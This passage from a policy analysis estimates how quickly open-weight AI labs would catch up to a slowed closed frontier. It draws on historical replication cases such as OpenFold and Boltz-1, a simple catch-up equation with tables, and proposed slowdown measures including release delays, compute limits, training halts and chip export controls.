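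Open models took about two years to approach GPT-3 and now trail the closed frontier by around half a year. Over that time, companies with their own chips and full-time staff largely replaced volunteers and public consortia as the developers of open models. This suggests that steady funding did more to shorten the lag than the number of volunteers.

Biologists reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-shape predictor, in under two years. RoseTTAFold, an academic model, came close to AlphaFold 2 seven months after DeepMind announced its results. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and trained parameters in July 2021, but not its training code. An academic group wrote its own training code and used it to train OpenFold, which was about as accurate as AlphaFold 2 when it came out in June 2022.

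AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, appeared in May 2024. DeepMind published a detailed description but initially let outsiders use the system only through a website with strict limits. Six months later, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model with roughly the same accuracy.

| Original | Open version | Months later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapReduce | Hadoop | 14 | worked, but still slower in 2008 |
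| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | much smaller and weaker |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM | 26 | same size, weaker in English |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | 7 | less accurate |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | 19 | about equal |
| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1 | 6 | about equal |

The months for AlphaFold 2 run from November 2020, when DeepMind showed its results at a competition.

AlphaFold was unusually easy to reproduce. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, roughly a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Most of its training data came from a public database of protein structures that scientists had built up over decades. Every team could also see how close it was from its results in an independent competition. A lab trying to reproduce a frontier language model has to guess much of the training data and pay for far more computation.

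In the AlphaFold case, open developers did go beyond the design they copied. In June 2025 the MIT group and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2. Unlike AlphaFold 3, it also predicts how strongly a potential drug binds to its target. This is a useful extension of a known approach, and copying and extending the design took 13 months in total. But Recursion provided a supercomputer, so a company again paid for the step that volunteers would have found hardest.

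### Patches and weights

Someone who wants to improve Firefox can write 20 lines of code at home, run the browser to see whether they work, and send them to a maintainer who can read them. Most large programs are split into modules, so a change to bookmarks rarely breaks printing. Thousands of such patches, from people who never meet, can add up to a better browser.

Contributors can't improve a base model by correcting individual lines, as they can with software, because pretraining adjusts almost all the weights together and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. Raymond's argument about bugs therefore only partly applies, since a crowd can find a model's faults but can't fix them cheaply.

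Developers can sometimes combine models. If two groups fine-tune copies of the same base, the simplest method is to average their changes:

merged weights = base weights + ½ × (change by group A + change by group B)

When two groups modify copies of the same model, averaging the copies' weights works best if the changes are small. Averaging also halves each group's changes, which may push the same weight in opposite directions. Averaging two models that different labs pretrained from scratch usually produces nonsense, because weights in the same position play different roles in the two networks.

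The costs also differ in size and timing. Mozilla spent $8.2 million in all of 2005, while renting the chips for Beam's two main training stages would cost around $56 million. Each version of Firefox kept most of the code from the one before, but a lab that wants a much larger base model usually has to start again from random weights. Pooling chips from different places spreads the work, but someone still has to pay for the computing.

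The open labs don't much resemble Raymond's bazaar. Moonshot and DeepSeek have managers, budgets and full-time staff, and they give a model away once it's finished, which is closer to what Raymond called the cathedral model. This weakens the Halloween memo's prediction as much as Raymond's, because the memo's prediction rested on doubt that a leaderless crowd could choose a direction, and DeepSeek's founder can choose one himself. An open lab at the frontier would still have to pay to test untried ideas. Lerner and Tirole's account of companies fits these labs better than either theory of crowds.

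Volunteers do help with the software around a model. In March 2023, days after Meta's first LLaMA models became available, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run them on a laptop. Hundreds of people have since improved it. Tools for running models, building agents and testing the results are ordinary code, so the history of Linux and Apache is a good guide to how they might develop.

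Switching AI models is also easier than switching office software was. A company that uses a model through a programming interface can often try another by changing a few lines of code, although it then has to check that its product still works. An open model that caught up would therefore face less of the reluctance to switch that has protected Microsoft Office for decades.

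## What open development would do under different slowdowns

How soon open labs would pass a slowed frontier depends on how far behind they start, how fast they improve on their own and how much they gain from following it. An equation can combine these three factors, but only as an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured the last two.

### A simple model of following

Let F be the best closed model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and O the best open model's score. Each year, the open score rises by

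s + k(F − O)

Here s is the number of points a year that open labs would gain with nobody ahead of them, and k is how many more points a year they gain for each point they are behind. Once O passes F, open labs gain only s points a year.

Assume that the closed frontier rises 15 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 that Epoch AI measures, and that open models trail by 8 points. If the gap is stable, open labs must also be improving by 15 points a year, so

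s + 8k = 15

At that speed, the frontier takes 6.4 months to rise 8 points, yet Epoch AI puts the lag at four months. Epoch's lenient rule for ties explains part of the mismatch. Another reason is that progress comes in separate releases rather than along a smooth curve, as scaling01 points out. When a closed lab releases a much better model, the gap in points jumps, but the lag is still measured from the day a closed model first passed the open one. The calculations here use the gap in points.

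If the closed frontier stops, open models reach it after

t = ln(1 + 8k/s) / k

years, or simply 8/s if k is zero. The table shows three possibilities.

| Share of open labs' speed that comes from following | s | k | Months to reach the stopped frontier | Speed afterwards (points a year) | Points beyond it two years after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 22 |
| Half | 7.5 | 0.94 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |
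| Three quarters | 3.75 | 1.41 | 12 | 3.75 | 4 |

Open models catch up within about a year in all three cases, but their progress after that differs greatly. Without the stop, closed labs would have raised the frontier by 30 points in two years. With the stop, open labs would raise it by 22 points in the same period if none of their speed came from following closed labs, and by only 4 if three quarters of it did.

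If the frontier slows without stopping, open models overtake it only if the frontier's new speed is below s. Otherwise the gap settles at (new speed − s)/k. With the frontier at half speed, fully independent open labs would overtake it in about 13 months. Labs that got half their speed from following the frontier would keep closing the gap but never overtake it, and labs that got three quarters of their speed that way would settle 2.7 points behind.

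Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In *America First*, mtslive proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. If the share is high, pacing American models might slow AI everywhere without a treaty, though mtslive admits this is speculation. The estimates of how many months distillation saves don't settle the question, because they measure how far ahead it puts developers, not how fast they progress.

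### ChinaTalk's case for slowing alone

In December 2026, ChinaTalk argued that slowing down would cost the leader less than most people expect. The argument rests on these premises:

- Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 if they couldn't follow.
- The true lead is perhaps two months longer than release dates suggest, because American labs hold back their strongest models.
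- Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last one, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses relatively little ground.
- Chinese labs are too short of chips to take full advantage of an opening.

From these premises, ChinaTalk argues that limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in research, would cost the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. If labs kept building at full speed and only delayed releasing their models, it expects the true gap to hold or even widen, because followers would have less to learn from. It concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

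The most serious objection is that closed labs are already blocking followers from distilling their models. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If distillation has largely stopped, followers have already lost much of what they would lose in a slowdown, and the leader would lose more by slowing than ChinaTalk expects.

ChinaTalk doubts that distillation has stopped. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sellers also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible versions of hidden reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also protects little when a model works as a coding agent, because the customer can still see every edit and command. Chinese labs appear to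 copy most and trail least in coding, and AI research is largely coding.

The argument is also about China rather than open weights. Export controls don't limit an American open lab's supply of chips, so the last premise fits Reflection much less well than Moonshot.

### Four kinds of slowdown

Proposals for slowing AI fall roughly into four kinds, which change different parts of the equation.

| Measure | Closed frontier | Open labs' own speed (s) | Gain from following (k) | Frontier that outsiders can see |
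|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed releases | keeps its speed | unchanged | unchanged, but open labs follow older models | pauses, then runs late |
| Limits on compute or automated research | slows | unchanged, unless freed chips reach open labs | unchanged, or higher if labs must publish more | slows |
| Halt to large training at named labs | slows, then stops | higher if chips and staff move to open labs | unchanged, but worth less as the gap closes | rises briefly, then stops |
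| Rules that also bind open labs | depends on the rule | lower | lower if the rules stop distillation | depends on the rule |

### Delayed releases

If closed labs train at full speed but release later, open labs can learn only from older models. The second term of the equation becomes k(V − O), where V is the best closed model that outsiders can use.

With an extra six-month delay, V stays flat for six months and then rises at the usual speed, 7.5 points behind F. Independent open labs would come within half a point of the public frontier while staying 8 points behind the private one. Labs that got half their speed from following would also seem to be catching up, but their gap to the private frontier would grow from 8 points to 9.5 after six months and about 12 after a year, and would eventually approach 15.5. So if open labs depend on released models, ChinaTalk is right that a delay could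 widen the gap.

Followers would still learn a little about unreleased models from announcements and departing employees.

A very long delay also stops serving its purpose once an open lab publishes an equally capable model, because holding back the closed one no longer keeps that capability from anyone.

### Limits on compute or automated research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and, from January 2027, use at most 15% of their compute for research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They also illustrate a milder version, in which a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19%.

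Under the Institute for Progress's rule for converting compute into months, the milder cut would shorten the lead that compute alone should give American labs by 5.7 months, from 13 to 7.3. Chinese labs would then end up 3.7 months behind if distillation always recovers half of the lead, or less than one month behind if it always recovers 6.5 months. American labs would stay ahead in both cases, as ChinaTalk argues.

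Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a cut in compute would cause a lasting loss of speed. On that basis, the milder cut would slow the frontier from 15 points a year to about 8, and independent open labs would overtake it after 14 months. Open labs that got half their speed from following the frontier would settle half a point behind it, and those that got three quarters would settle 3 points behind.

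The two approaches differ most on long slowdowns. A leader can tolerate a one-time loss of six months, but not a permanent loss of nearly half its speed, unless followers depend heavily on the leader.

Parrack still thinks US labs could slow down without falling behind China. The United States has about nine times China's compute, so its labs could match Chinese research with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety and security. A steadier pace might not even delay them overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

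Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as each of four Chinese labs, the four working together would have more than the American lab. But such a national project might well keep its weights secret. It would then threaten the American lead without replacing closed models with open ones.

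AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another kind of limit, under which companies could use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This would allow faster progress at first than a compute limit would, but slow progress more later, when more capable AI contributes more to research.

Under this nine-month rule, open labs could use research assistants roughly as good as the ones closed labs were allowed to use, or slightly better. Open labs' best models match closed models that were released about six months earlier and may have finished training about eight months earlier. The rule would probably also lead companies to sell new models before using them in their own research, so followers would have newer models to learn from. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave closed labs with clearly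 better tools than open labs.

### A halt to large training at named labs

A complete halt corresponds to the model's stopped-frontier case, except that closed labs would still have completed models left to release. If these are two months ahead of public models, as ChinaTalk estimates, releasing them would raise the target by 2.5 points and add about two months to each catch-up time.

AI Futures Project would enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It identifies two weaknesses: companies could generate training data for later use, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

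A ban on large pretraining runs alone would leave more room for progress, because closed labs could continue post-training. If post-training can add about nine months of progress in coding and maths, as the estimate for open base models suggested, frontier progress in those fields would slow gradually before stopping, and open labs would still have advances to follow during that time.

The effect of a halt also depends on which labs it covers. If it covered OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Google would soon lead and open labs could follow it instead.

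AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It puts the current US lead at only 4 to 8 months, but expects catching up to take longer because it believes much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Its estimate is close to the 12 months in the model's most dependent case, where a one-year halt would erase closed labs' lead but hardly put them behind. AI Futures Project likewise concludes that a unilateral slowdown could provide at most about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide several years or even decades.

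### Rules that also bind open labs

A slowdown lasts longer if it also reduces s or k. Current AI laws barely reduce either for open labs, but a partial test of this approach began in autumn 2026 with US chip controls and the closed labs' defences against distillation.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution separates the two effects in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Blocking distillation slows the post-training of interim models in the near term, so it mainly reduces k. Restricting rented computing power slows the large pretraining runs behind flagship models and mainly reduces s.

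Early reports fit this division, though they come from unnamed people familiar with the companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Better defences against distillation helped delay it, and the chip rules could push it into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power.

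If each Moonshot release still brought the same improvement, the company would improve half as fast. Halving s roughly models this for labs that get half their speed from following. Their gap would grow from 8 points to 12 if the frontier kept its speed, and they would need 14 months instead of 9 to reach a stopped frontier. Twelve points is almost ten months of frontier progress, close to the nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware reported as a possibility. If k also halved, the gap would eventually reach 24 points.

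Moonshot is unusually exposed to a loss of rented compute because it prefers to rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. Losing all of that rented compute would set Chinese labs back about two months under the Institute for Progress's rule.

The actual loss could be much smaller. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, and officials could interpret that exemption broadly. Intermediaries have also already moved restricted chips to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because Donald Trump pressured Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang a week after the rule's publication.

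Some labs could also lose more speed than any smooth equation would predict. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. If one of them stalled, investors might stop funding it, and its speed could fall to zero. By contrast, Alibaba and Tencent have other income and are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips.

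China's government could also slow its labs. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and issued the first approvals. In July 2026, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described reported meetings about restricting the release of China's strongest models abroad, but the government had not made a decision. Such a restriction would stop the open index from rising even if the labs kept improving their models.

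Applying a slowdown to every lab has a political drawback. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the largest labs' power just as others are trying to catch up. Rules that held every lab to the same pace would do this by preserving the existing gap, while a slowdown that exempted followers would let them narrow it.

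### Freed chips and staff

A closed lab that does less research has chips to spare. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses most of them to serve customers, which raises the share of its compute used for serving them from 19% to 51%. That much extra capacity would probably lower prices and take business from open labs, which need the revenue for their own research.

The company could also rent the chips to an open lab, as SpaceX already does. An open lab with a tenth of the company's compute could double its own compute by renting less than a quarter of the freed chips. Under Parrack's square-root relation, that would raise s from 7.5 to nearly 11. A slowdown that limited each company's research without controlling where the spare chips went could therefore speed up that company's competitors.

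AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend perhaps a quarter of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the results and code. Publishing removes the incentive to disguise capabilities work as safety research, since competitors would also get the benefits. Those competitors include open labs, so any advances from this research would help them.

Researchers might also move. Their knowledge of what had worked could quickly advance an open lab, but wouldn't permanently speed up its progress. In an older analysis, AI Futures Project argues that compute limits progress more than talent does, and notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. New staff would be most useful to an open lab that also got new chips. If only China's chips became scarce, researchers might leave China instead. Mint quotes an investor in Shanghai who worries that talent will follow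 computing power.

### AI systems as researchers

The equation treats s as constant, but AI systems that do research could change it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects closed labs to widen their lead in the next few years, even if the ratio of compute stays the same, because they can run more of the best models. Open labs would then be further behind when a slowdown began.

After a halt, this advantage would shrink as open models caught up. An open lab that took the lead would have the best model available to help with its research, and each improvement could speed up the next, so s would rise over time. The speeds of 3.75 to 15 points a year after overtaking could therefore be too low for a long halt.

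Chips would limit this acceleration. AI Futures Project considered an extreme case in which AI systems as productive as the best human researchers increased research talent a thousandfold. Progress in that case was only 25 times faster, because experiments limited how quickly ideas could be tested. An open lab with a tenth of a closed lab's compute could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so it would accelerate more slowly than a closed lab at full speed.

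### Whether cheap open models already slow the frontier

Cheap open models might themselves slow the closed labs. Closed labs fund research with revenue and with money from investors who expect high profits. If customers can get a slightly weaker model for much less, closed labs can't charge as much. They then have less to spend on chips, and the frontier advances more slowly.

Competition from open models probably does slow closed labs, but only slightly. If it reduced a closed lab's research compute by a fifth, the lab would lose about one month of progress under the Institute for Progress's rule. Open labs also haven't taken much of the market. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But competition also gives closed labs a strong reason to stay ahead, because customers pay them extra for it.

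Lower margins would matter much more during a slowdown. A closed lab that stopped improving could charge extra only until open models caught up, which takes 6 to 12 months in the model. After that, it would increasingly compete with companies that host free models and charge little more than the cost of computing. After a two-year halt, it might not have enough money to resume at its old speed.

Release delays would do less damage, since a lab could still sell each model eventually. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose some revenue but doubts that Chinese labs would gain all of it. A closed lab worried about its margins would still have good reason to limit a voluntary pause to a few months, or to ask for rules that also bind open labs.
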